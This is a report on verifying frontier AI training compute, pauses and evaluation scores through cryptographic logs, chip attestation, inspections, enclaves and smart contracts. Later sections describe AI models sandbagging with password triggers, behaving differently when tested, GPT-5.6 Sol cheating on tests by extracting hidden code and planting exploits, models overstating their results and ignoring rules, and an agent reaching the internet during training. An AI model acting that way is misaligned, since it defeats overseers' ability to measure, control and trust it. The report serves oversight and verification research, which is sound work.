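*zkDL* (2023) introduced what it describes as the first such proof for deep learning. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presented Kaizen, a system that doesn't require the developer to fix the number of training steps in advance. This line of work covers models far below frontier size. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) as reporting that such proofs would multiply the compute needed for training by about 500,000.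 At that rate, the example developer's 90-day run would take about 123,000 years on the same chips.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a cheaper design in June 2026. Existing systems convert the model's arithmetic into a form that suits the proof, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed. The new design would check the chips' actual rounding, and only for a random sample of results. It would work like this:

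1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the procedure, the dataset, the starting weights and a maximum number of operations.
2. During training, the chips hash intermediate results from every layer, and the developer publishes the hashes.
3. A device on the network cables separately hashes the messages that pass between machines.
4. An auditor picks a step. The developer reruns it and proves that randomly chosen results follow from the committed inputs and match the recorded messages.

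The network device is needed because the developer produces every other commitment and could otherwise fabricate a consistent record of work that never took place. By the same calculation as before, the chance that a random sample of 4,605 entries misses an error affecting 1 percent of all entries is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20.

Each proof also carries a running total. If F(t) is the number of operations up to step t, the proof shows that

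F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t, and F(t) ≤ the committed maximum.

This is the right statement to prove for a regulator with a compute threshold. By contrast, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a proof that a finished model reaches a stated score on inputs an auditor chose. The computation this proof requires does not grow with the number of training steps, but the proof does not establish how many steps were run.

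Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the system would add $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a $100 million training run for a model with 405 billion parameters, mostly to make the arithmetic repeatable. Saving the weights after each of 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, which is modest for a cluster that can train such a model. These are estimates for a system that nobody has built.

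They consider the riskiest part to be a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has demonstrated. They presumably mean a proof that uses the chips' own rounding, since they credit earlier systems with proving backward passes in converted arithmetic. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres. Its designers expect to add these later, but acknowledge that the first two matter more and more at the frontier. Until then, a developer could have an excellent proof for its initial training but nothing comparable for the reinforcement learning that follows.

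### Chips that sign their own records

Hardware can produce evidence with much less overhead, through a process called attestation. An enclave, a protected area of a processor, hashes the code it loads and signs a statement of what it ran. The signing key comes from the chip's maker, and a reader checks the signature against the maker's public key. If the code counts operations, the regulator receives a figure that the developer did not write.

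The reader has to assume that the maker gave keys only to genuine chips, that the protected code has no exploitable flaw, and that nobody has extracted a key. Researchers have broken enclaves from several makers. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation, and a developer has that access to its own chips. But most such attacks leave physical damage that an inspector could find later, so attestation is more convincing when the owner knows that someone may inspect the chips.

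Inspection does not help a reader who distrusts the maker. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments or from their own. The regulator in the example might accept a signature from an American chip, but the foreign government probably would not.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a more ambitious architecture called FlexHEG, which puts a separate processor next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure that erases its secrets if someone breaks in. The processor could count operations without double-counting, and could support a claim that the chip did not do certain work. Such a claim covers only the chips that have the extra processor.

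### Finding a run that nobody logged

In Liu's system, the verifier registers one attempt for each random number it issues, and an abandoned attempt counts as a failure. Otherwise, a developer that falsified 300 steps could repeat the run until it passed, which would take about 20 attempts on average. But the system has no record of a run that the developer never registers. A developer could also train in secret for 40 days and then register a run that starts from the resulting weights, because the method shows the starting weights to the verifier but guarantees nothing else about them.

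Shavit's scheme from 2023 starts from the chips instead of the log:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly stops the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It keeps a hash of the copy on the chip or sends a signed hash to a server that the inspectors trust.
2. The owner links each hash to a committed record of the run that produced the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a list of all the owner's chips. They confirm the serial number of each one, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.
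4. The inspectors and the owner check that the committed record really leads to the copied weights.

A hash without a matching record exposes a hidden run. The weights have to be copied at random moments because the owner could otherwise load harmless weights just before each copy. Each chip holds only a piece of a large model, but that is enough to identify the run because the piece contains millions or billions of values that no unrelated run would produce.

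The number of chips to inspect depends on how many the hidden run needs. Shavit gives the formula

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm))) × Tm/T.

Here s is the number of chips to inspect in each period of Tm days, and p is the desired chance of detection. H is the threshold in operations, a is the number of operations per chip per day, T is the length of the run in days, C is the number of chips on the list, and f is the average number of copies per chip per day. The fraction H/(aTC) is the share of chips that the run occupies, and 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that a chip made at least one copy during the period.

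A copy made before the run reaches the threshold doesn't prove a violation, so the formula covers only the part of the run after the threshold, and it guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold. If the example developer spends 30 days taking a secret run from 10^25 to 2×10^25 operations, the run occupies 9,645 of its 50,000 chips. With one copy every ten days on average, inspectors need to examine 12 chips to have a 90 percent chance of catching it. If the developer spreads the work over 90 days, it needs only a third as many chips at a time, but the inspectors come three times. They then have to examine 13 chips a month, so going slowly barely helps the developer avoid detection.

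Small runs are much harder to find. The following figures from Shavit give the inspections needed each year for a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days, for H100 chips working at their peak:

| Size of run (operations) | Inspections with 100,000 chips | Inspections with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14×10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9×10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27×10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

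Shavit also estimated the staff needed for a worldwide system to detect training runs of about 10^25 operations among 10 million faster chips. It would need about 232,000 chip inspections a year, which would take 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The comparison makes the staffing look feasible, but the number of AI chips has grown a great deal since 2023, and the number of inspections would grow with it.

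### Chips that are not on the list

All these figures assume that the list of chips is complete. If a secret run uses only undeclared chips, inspectors will never find it by sampling the declared ones. If a secret run uses a number of chips equal to 1 percent of the declared fleet, but only half of those chips are on the list, 300 inspections have a 78 percent chance of catching it, instead of 95 percent.

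A training run on a modest undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips like those of the example developer would pass the European threshold on day 29 and California's on day 290. A regulator that has no estimate of how many chips are undeclared can therefore say very little about coverage, even if every declared chip passes inspection.

Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. This does not deal with the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold by 2023. Many of these lacked the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to locate some of them. Companies could also each lend a small share of their chips to a joint training run. Inspectors would then have to treat the companies as a single owner and sample chips from all of them.

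Declared chips can also escape monitoring. The same hardware runs climate models and other scientific software, and the firmware has no simple way to distinguish these from training. Shavit concedes that some chips would have to be exempt until someone finds one. An owner who can choose which chips are exempt can use them to train in secret.

Cankaya suggests monitoring the cables between machines instead of the chips. Inspectors would install simple devices that record all the traffic and pass on only hashes of it. Later they could demand randomly chosen parts of the traffic and have the work repeated in a sealed facility that releases only the verdict. Guards and sensors would protect the equipment, because the design does not rely on any chip both sides must trust. Cankaya argues that a total operation count reveals too little about covert work, and that the record should identify each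 pass through a model.

### How much of this is ready

None of these methods is ready for a frontier run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept of their zero-knowledge design in about 36 months, or mid-2029, and chips built specially for verification in six to ten years. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) likewise describes proofs of how a developer made a model, including the computation used, as a longer-term goal.

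Designs for existing hardware could be ready sooner. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware. Cankaya wants a system that can be installed in data centres within weeks or months, using ordinary components where possible. But these are Cankaya's requirements for the design, and the paper is a working draft in which Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes.

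Better ways to protect secrets may matter as much as better measurement, because a developer will resist any scheme that exposes its weights or methods. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic of how the parties to a check could inspect the check's code together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests having AI systems analyze sensitive data and release only a harmless result. It estimates that this is one to four years away, partly because the models would need to become better at resisting manipulation.

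### Confirming a pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that this was the company's second pause. An outsider would find a pause harder to confirm than an operation count, because they would have to show that no training or evaluation of those models took place.

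The claim needs exact terms before it can be checked. According to OpenAI's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run reached the public internet on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped that run. It "subsequently" decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, so the wider pause may have begun after 20 September. A checkable statement would give a separate start time for each activity and list the models by fingerprint.

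It would also have to deal with reinforcement learning. A pause in these terms still lets the models answer questions without tools, so a developer could spend the eleven days generating answers and start training on them the day after. Whether that breaks the pause depends on the same rule that decides whether generated answers count toward the compute total.

A training log with no entries for those days would fit a real pause and unlogged training equally well. The weights provide slightly better evidence. If the log contains a fingerprint of the last state saved before the pause, an auditor can replay the first steps after the pause and confirm that the run resumed from that state. But the developer could have trained a copy in the meantime.

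To rule that out, an outsider would need a record of what all the chips were doing:

- a list of every chip that the company owned or rented, with a commitment to it from before the pause
- commitments to the weights of every model that existed when the pause began
- hashes of the weights in each chip's memory, taken at random moments during the pause
- training records for any smaller models that the company went on training

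The inspectors could then use the fact that training changes a model's weights at every step, while answering customers' questions does not. A hash of the weights taken during the pause should therefore match either a model that already existed or a declared run of a smaller one. A hash that matched neither would need an explanation.

An eleven-day pause is short for this method. With one copy every ten days on average, a chip has only a 67 percent chance of making any copy during the pause. If 1 percent of the chips trained in secret throughout, 300 inspections would have an 87 percent chance of catching them, and the inspectors would need 448 to reach 95 percent. More frequent copies would solve this, with some loss of speed. The company would also need the system in place beforehand, because an incident like the one on 20 September comes without warning.

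*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) gives a way to check that a data centre is not doing frontier training, without stopping its other work or revealing secrets. According to the paper, ordinary use of models has a property, compartmentalization, that frontier training cannot have, and the paper gives protocols to test for it. This method fits the OpenAI case well, since the company could have kept serving customers during the test.

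Governments could also make covert training impractical instead of trying to detect it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wiping the chips' memory every few minutes so a developer could not move new weights to the machines that use them. It estimates that such measures might take about a year to set up, so they suit a long pause under a treaty better than a sudden one at a single company.

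Outsiders who want to confirm the September pause have OpenAI's account and news reports that quote the company. A signed log of its training runs would have committed OpenAI to exact times and models, but without the list of chips, outsiders could have confirmed only that the logged runs had stopped.

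## Whether a logged evaluation result means what it says

Even if inspectors could account for every chip, they would know only how much computation a developer had done, not what the resulting model can do. Suppose the example developer gives its finished model a chemistry test of 500 questions and logs a score of 70 percent. The developer can often get a high or a low score without logging a false number. As with compute, it may want a high score for investors and a low one for the regulator, who might take a high score as a sign that the model could help someone make a weapon.

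### What an evaluation entry has to fix

A reader who wants to check the score has to be able to repeat the test. The entry should contain the following, or at least commitments to them:

| Field | Why the score depends on it |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the exact weights | Developers test many versions of a model and release only some |
| Questions and prompts | Instructions or worked examples before a question can change the answer |
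| Tools | A model with web search may answer questions it would otherwise miss |
| Sampling settings | They control how much chance affects the model's choice of words |
| Attempts per question, and runs of the whole test | More attempts give more chances to succeed |
| Scoring code | It decides which answers count as correct |
| Every answer, and the total score | Readers can use the answers to recompute the total |

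The number of attempts can greatly change a model's logged success rate. A model that solves a task 30 percent of the time has a 1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and a developer could truthfully log either figure as the model's success rate.

A change to the scoring code can also change the result for the same model. In April 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers written in the form "The best answer is A". This raised its overall index for Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43, but for the larger Llama 4 Maverick only from 49 to 50, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

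Developers already publish some details of their evaluations. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. All three reports were weak at providing examples of the test material and describing the conditions used to draw out the model's abilities. A developer may have good reason to withhold questions about weapons, but it could log a cryptographic commitment to them and reveal the questions only to the regulator.

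### The best of twenty

A complete entry can still mislead if the developer chose it from many others. Suppose the developer has 20 variants of its model, all equally good, each of which would answer 70 percent of questions correctly on an extremely long test. With 500 questions, luck moves each score up or down, and the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points.

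The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, and the lowest is equally far below it. The best variant will therefore score about 73.8 percent and the worst about 66.2 percent. A developer can log the higher score to impress investors or the lower one to stay below a regulator's danger threshold. Anyone who repeats the chosen variant's test with the same settings should get about the same score.

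Variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, which reduces the effect. If the errors in any two variants' scores have correlation ρ, the average gain from choosing the best is

1.87 × 2.05 × √(1 − ρ) percentage points.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in a family of small fine-tuned models. It was 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the random sample, and 0.92 when they treated whole subjects in one of the two tests that way. For the 20 variants, this would give:

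| Correlation between variants' scores | Average score of the best variant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73.8% |
| 0.46 | 72.8% |
| 0.92 | 71.1% |

A reader of a public leaderboard usually doesn't know how many variants there were or how correlated they were. Yang and Chen ask how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead stopped being good evidence. In one of their examples, a lead is still good evidence with as many as 17 variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56, but not with 27. They also examined 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 391 lacked statistical support even without an adjustment for selection.

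If the log listed every variant tested, readers could count them instead of guessing. If it also included each variant's answers, readers could estimate the correlation between variants.

### The dispute over Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method known as the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. On Arena's scale, a model with score A beats one with score B with probability

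1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 percent of the time.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a site that ranks models by human votes, according to a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. That version ranked second. LMArena later tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd, The Decoder reported. The experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, and LMArena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters.

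heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

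An evaluation entry would have exposed the substitution. Anyone could have hashed the weights Meta had published for the standard version and found that they did not match the fingerprint logged with the score of 1417.

The same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, raised the separate problem of selection. A provider could test many variants and publish a score only for the one it preferred. The researchers analysed 2 million votes covering 243 models from 42 providers. In samples from January to March 2025, they found Meta privately testing 27 variants on the main leaderboard before the Llama 4 release, and Google testing 10. The paper discloses that some of them worked for Cohere, a rival developer with its own models on the leaderboard.

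The paper estimates the benefit in two ways. The first is a simulation, for which it gives inconsistent results. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. The second is an experiment on the live site, in which two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

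Arena replied that the researchers had simply chosen the spread of scores in their simulation, and that this choice determined the result. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also noted that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical response, adds that variants can differ in quality as well as in luck, and that helping a provider find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

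The live experiment suggests a gain larger than 11 points, although LMArena is right about the simulation. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points. If these are 95 percent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies tested for equally long would gain about 21 points by luck, assuming independent errors. Further votes would shrink the gain. Under its May 2025 rules, if more than 10 variants were in private testing at once, LMArena labels the released model's score "provisional" until the model collects 2,000 fresh votes. If 3,000 earlier votes still count, those fresh votes would reduce a lucky gain of 11 points to about 7.

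Willison objected that Arena, in its first response, skipped the point he found most interesting, that companies could submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw every score but the best. Singh and colleagues recommended permanently publishing every result, including those of private variants, and limiting each provider to perhaps three variants at a time. With every score public, outsiders could calculate the effect of selection themselves.

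### Committing before the test

A training log can apply the same rule to tests that the developer runs itself, much as *SciCheck* has scientists register their training plans. It would work like this:

1. Before the test, the developer logs the fingerprint of the weights, the settings, the number of runs, and commitments to the questions and scoring code.
2. It posts the log head, which independent countersigners sign, so that nobody can backdate the plan.
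3. It runs the test and logs every result, including runs that crashed.
4. Readers check that the number of results matches the plan.

If the developer planned 20 runs and logged only one, readers can see that 19 are missing. If it logged all 20, readers can use the average. The developer should also state in the plan what happens after a crash, because it could otherwise stop a run that was going badly and call it a technical failure.

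This doesn't help with tests run outside the log, and inspectors are very unlikely to find those. Suppose the developer's model has a trillion parameters and writes 2,000 tokens for each of the 500 questions. At two operations per parameter for each generated token, the whole test takes

500 × 2,000 × 2×10^12 = 2×10^18 operations.

One of the developer's chips does that much work in 83 minutes of training. The chip inspections that can find a hidden training run have almost no chance of finding a hidden test. The developer could try all 20 variants in private, pick the one that scored 73.8 percent, and commit to a single run of that variant. If the logged run used the same questions, the score would again be close to 73.8 percent.

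Testing the chosen variant on new questions solves most of this problem. Its luck on the old questions does not carry over, so its expected score falls back to 70 percent. The regulator doesn't have to find the private tests if someone else supplies questions that the developer has never seen. The developer can still choose a variant that really is better or weaker, so the regulator also needs to check that the tested model's fingerprint matches the released model's.

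### Secret questions for a secret model

Test questions remain new only while the developer cannot see them. If an evaluator sends them to the developer's servers, they may end up in the next model's training data, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models. The evaluator could instead ask for a copy of the weights, but developers rarely hand those over.

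An enclave allows both sides to keep their secrets, although they have to trust the chip's maker. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that uses OpenMined's PySyft software:

1. One side starts the enclave, and each side obtains and checks a signed hash of the software inside it.
2. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator uploads its questions and scoring code.
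3. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own, provided that a tool confirms those parts call only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they agreed should receive it.

The enclave should also hash the weights it received and sign that hash together with the score, so that readers can match the tested model to an entry in the training log.

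OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so there was nothing to keep secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced a test with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, an institute for AI evaluation, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from the industry group MLCommons that no model had processed before. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

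The announcement states that Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives a more qualified account, with several departures from the design:

- Gemini relied on proprietary Google code that the team could not replace with open-source functions in time, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because Google's build process uses private signing keys.
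- Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's statement of what it was running.
- AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them outside the enclave, so the enclave's signature does not cover the scoring.

The third shortfall matters most because the test ran on Google's cloud, so AVERI relied partly on Google to confirm that Google could not see AVERI's prompts. That seems a reasonable compromise for this pilot, since stealing the prompts would have gained Google little and risked a scandal, but a foreign government would want an independent party to verify the enclave's attestation.

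The technical report describes the set-up but does not give the model's score. The pilot used a single H100 chip, and Trask and colleagues say larger models will need enclaves spread across many machines. They see human work as the main bottleneck, because lawyers must draft agreements and engineers must review code. The protected chips add less than 5 percent to the computation.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

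With a zero-knowledge proof, the reader would not have to trust a chip maker or a cloud company. The developer commits to its weights, runs the test, and produces a proof that those weights, with the agreed settings and scoring code, gave the stated score. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that checking such a proof usually takes far less work than repeating the computation. If the answers depend on random sampling, the developer has to fix the random seed in advance. Otherwise it could try many seeds and prove only the best result.

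In its basic form, however, the proof does not hide the questions from the developer, who needs them to run the model and make the proof. An evaluator would therefore have to reveal the questions only after the developer had committed to the weights, and not reuse them. That would suit a one-off test for a treaty, but a benchmark like that of MLCommons depends on reusing its questions, so an enclave is the better choice there.

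Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite two zero-knowledge systems from 2024 that could give evaluators deeper access without exposing secrets. They expect that both zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves must become easier to operate and more efficient at large computations before developers can use them reliably at scale. Enclaves are further along, having already handled a commercial model.

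### Models that hold back

An enclave or a proof can establish that a score is authentic, meaning that a particular model obtained it on a particular test. The score is valid only if it reflects what the model can do. If a model deliberately performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, its score is authentic but not valid.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners on how well evaluators can detect models that deliberately underperform. A red team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave three others harmless quirks that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team then had to work out which of the five were holding back.

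In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and was not allowed to train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that were not. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours, was allowed to train the models, and classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

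The two teams examined further methods together after the game. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* puts the number of methods tested at ten, in three groups:

| Methods | What the evaluator needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and trying special prompts | The model's outputs | Very little success, because the models imitated weaker ones closely |
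| Probes that look for signs of deception or sandbagging | The model's internal activations | More promising, but the harmless quirks caused false alarms |
| Further training on correct answers | Permission to train the model | One example from the same test restored full performance every time, but some innocent models improved too |

The experiment used only ten models, including five from a practice round, and a single blue team, so it cannot give reliable detection rates. The red team also directly trained the models to underperform, as a malicious developer might. Models that chose to underperform for their own reasons could be easier to detect, because they might reveal their reasoning, or harder, because they might resist the extra training.

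For a log, restoring a model's full performance may be more useful than detecting sandbagging. The developer could log two scores, one from the ordinary test and one from after the model had trained on a correct example. If the scores are 40 percent and 70 percent, a regulator concerned about danger can use 70 percent without deciding whether the model was holding back. This works best for questions with clear answers. For open-ended tasks, where a perfect example is hard to write, an evaluator still has to judge whether the model did its best. The regulator could also require the developer to keep the tested weights, so that evaluators can repeat the test when better methods exist, using the fingerprint to confirm that they have the same model.

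A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can already tell when someone is evaluating them and may act differently as a result. The log could include the share of transcripts in which the model mentioned being tested, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it, so a low share would not show that it was unaware.

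### Models that cheat

Cheating can also make a model's score too high. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. METR found that its result for the model depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

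Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 70 percent if cheating counts as success, 50 percent if it counts as failure, and 62.5 percent if the evaluator drops those 20 tasks. A developer that logged its rule for counting cheating before the test could not pick the most convenient score afterwards. Someone still has to read the transcripts and decide which solutions were cheating, and two careful readers may disagree. The log should include commitments to the disputed transcripts so that a second evaluator can review the same evidence.

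### Results that models write up

AI models now run experiments and write reports on them, so a developer may log a model's description of its own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had not seen. Their best effort achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, even though they ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

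If the human technique raised a score from 40 to 60 percent, a technique that achieved 15 percent of that gain would raise it only to 43 percent. A model might describe this as a substantial improvement, and the developer could sign and log the report unaltered. To guard against this, the log should keep the measurements separate from the write-up and link every figure in the write-up to its source entry. Software can then check the figures, but a person who knows the field has to judge whether "substantial" fairly describes a gain of three percentage points.

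The software that runs the experiments, rather than the AI agent, should write the log entries, using a signing key that the agent cannot access. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents ignored explicit rules about exploration time, review frequency and paper length. An agent told to log every attempt might ignore that rule as well.

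## What a smart contract can take over

Some checks in an audit of the example developer's log take no expertise, such as confirming that all 90 entries have valid signatures and arrived in order. A program can do these as well as a person. If it runs on a shared ledger, the developer, the regulator and the foreign government can all read its code and see what it did.

### Assisting a third party or replacing one

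Li and colleagues use certificate-based encryption as their example of a contract that assists a third party. Under this scheme, a recipient needs both a private key and an up-to-date certificate from a certificate authority to decrypt a message. A dishonest authority can therefore stop a recipient from decrypting messages by cancelling the certificate, and the recipient has no evidence that they never requested the cancellation. In their design, the authority is supposed to cancel a certificate only after the contract has checked the owner's signed request and added it to a public list.

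The authority still holds the master secret that produces certificates, so it can refuse to renew Bob's. But everyone can now see that the list contains no request from him. The contract can also reward or fine the authority under fixed rules.

A smart contract can replace the key curator in registration-based encryption, a scheme in which users generate their own keys. The curator combines everyone's public keys into a few short values that senders use to encrypt messages. It holds no secret, but a dishonest curator could register a second key in a user's name and read that user's messages. In Li and colleagues' version, the contract rejects a second key for a registered name. It puts each new user in a small Merkle tree and merges trees of equal size, so fourteen users end up in trees of eight, four and two. Anyone can repeat the merging and check the result.

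A smart contract could replace the host of a training log because keeping the log, like the curator's job, requires no secrets. It can only assist an auditor who opens sealed entries or reruns training steps, because that work is more like the certificate authority's and involves secrets.

### What the ledger charges

Ethereum charges a fee, measured in gas, for each step of computation and each piece of stored data, and limits the total gas in a block. In Li and colleagues' prototype of the key curator, merging two trees used the most gas of any operation, about 400,000. A block of 12,134,453 gas had room for roughly 30 merges, enough for 14 users.

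That limit was probably out of date when the paper appeared in 2022. The Ethereum Foundation's *protocol priorities update 2026* (2026) calls the recent rise from 30 million to 60 million gas the first significant increase since 2021. The last step, from 45 million to 60 million, came in November 2025, according to The Block's *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M* (2025). The earliest figures below come from *The Benefits of Deploying Smart Contracts on Trusted Third Parties* (Molina-Jimenez, Sfyrakis and colleagues, 2020).

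| Date | Block limit (gas) | Merges per block at the prototype's cost |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 4.7 million | 11 |
| February 2019 | 8.0 million | 19 |
| Li and colleagues' prototype | 12.1 million | 30 |
| Since November 2025 | 60 million | 148 |

At the current limit, about 70 users could register in one block. Li and colleagues treat their figure of 14 as the number of users the contract can support. That seems too pessimistic, because Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so the limit mainly determines how quickly users can join.

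*EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024) proposed capping each transaction at 16,777,216 gas, because a single transaction could otherwise use up a whole block. Ethereum has since adopted the cap, which makes long loops impractical. In a car insurance contract written by Molina-Jimenez and colleagues, each pass through one loop used 8,156 gas. At that rate, a contract that looped through a list of the example developer's 50,000 chips would use about 408 million gas and need 25 transactions. Storing only the list's Merkle root and checking a proof of 16 hashes for each chip that an inspector picks would use much less gas.

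A log with one head a day will stay well below these limits. The fees are a reason to keep the entries themselves off the ledger, which the developer would want to do anyway to keep them secret.

Molina-Jimenez and colleagues also point out that a smart contract does not have to run on a ledger. A trusted third party can run the same code on an ordinary server, without gas fees or waiting for other operators to agree, and can also help settle disputes. If the code runs in an enclave, the third party cannot alter it or read the data. This arrangement would be sensible for a regulator and a developer under one legal system. The foreign government would have more reason to insist on a ledger, because it would otherwise have to trust whoever ran the server and whoever made the enclave.

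### Tasks that reduce to a rule

A contract can take over an audit task if a fixed rule, applied to data on the ledger, always gives the answer. Several tasks for the example log meet this condition:

| Task | Rule |
|---|---|
| Keep log heads | Store one head for each day and never overwrite it |
| Check signatures | Reject a head unless the developer's registered key signed it |
| Order entries | Accept day 59 only after day 58, with a consistency proof between the two heads |
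| Detect two heads for one position | Record a violation if someone submits two signed heads with the same number of entries and different roots |
| Note a missed deadline | Mark a day as missed if a transaction arrives after the deadline and the day has no head |
| Draw random samples | Hash the latest head with a public random value that appears later, and use the result to pick training steps |
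| Hold and forfeit deposits | Pay the deposit to a named beneficiary after a violation, or return it on the end date |

The contract accepts only one head for each day, so a conflicting head can exist only off the ledger, perhaps in an email to investors. The contract can act on it only after someone who has it submits it.

Deadlines need some slack. Molina-Jimenez and colleagues warn that a transaction can wait for hours when the network is busy, and the operators who assemble blocks have some freedom to misstate the time. If the log's rules require a head every 24 hours, the contract might wait 30 hours before marking a day as missed.

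A block's hash is a convenient source of randomness for choosing samples, but an operator who dislikes the sample a new block would produce may be able to withhold the block. If a dishonest developer has a 5 percent chance of escaping one draw, bribing an operator to discard one bad draw and try again raises that chance to 1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8 percent. A separate public source of randomness would be safer, as long as the developer cannot influence it.

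### Repairing a contract

A contract's rules stay fixed, but the platform it runs on changes. According to the Ethereum Foundation (2026), an upgrade called Glamsterdam was still on test networks in December, with a test of a 200 million gas limit due on the 15th. The upgrade changes what some operations cost. Testing showed that it would make a few existing projects vulnerable because they relied on the platform's old rules. Developers postponed the next test, then decided to go ahead without altering the upgrade.

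The foundation also warned in December that BN254, a mathematical curve used in many zero-knowledge proofs on Ethereum, is now insecure. Ordinary wallets are not at risk. A contract that used this curve to check proofs of training might accept false ones.

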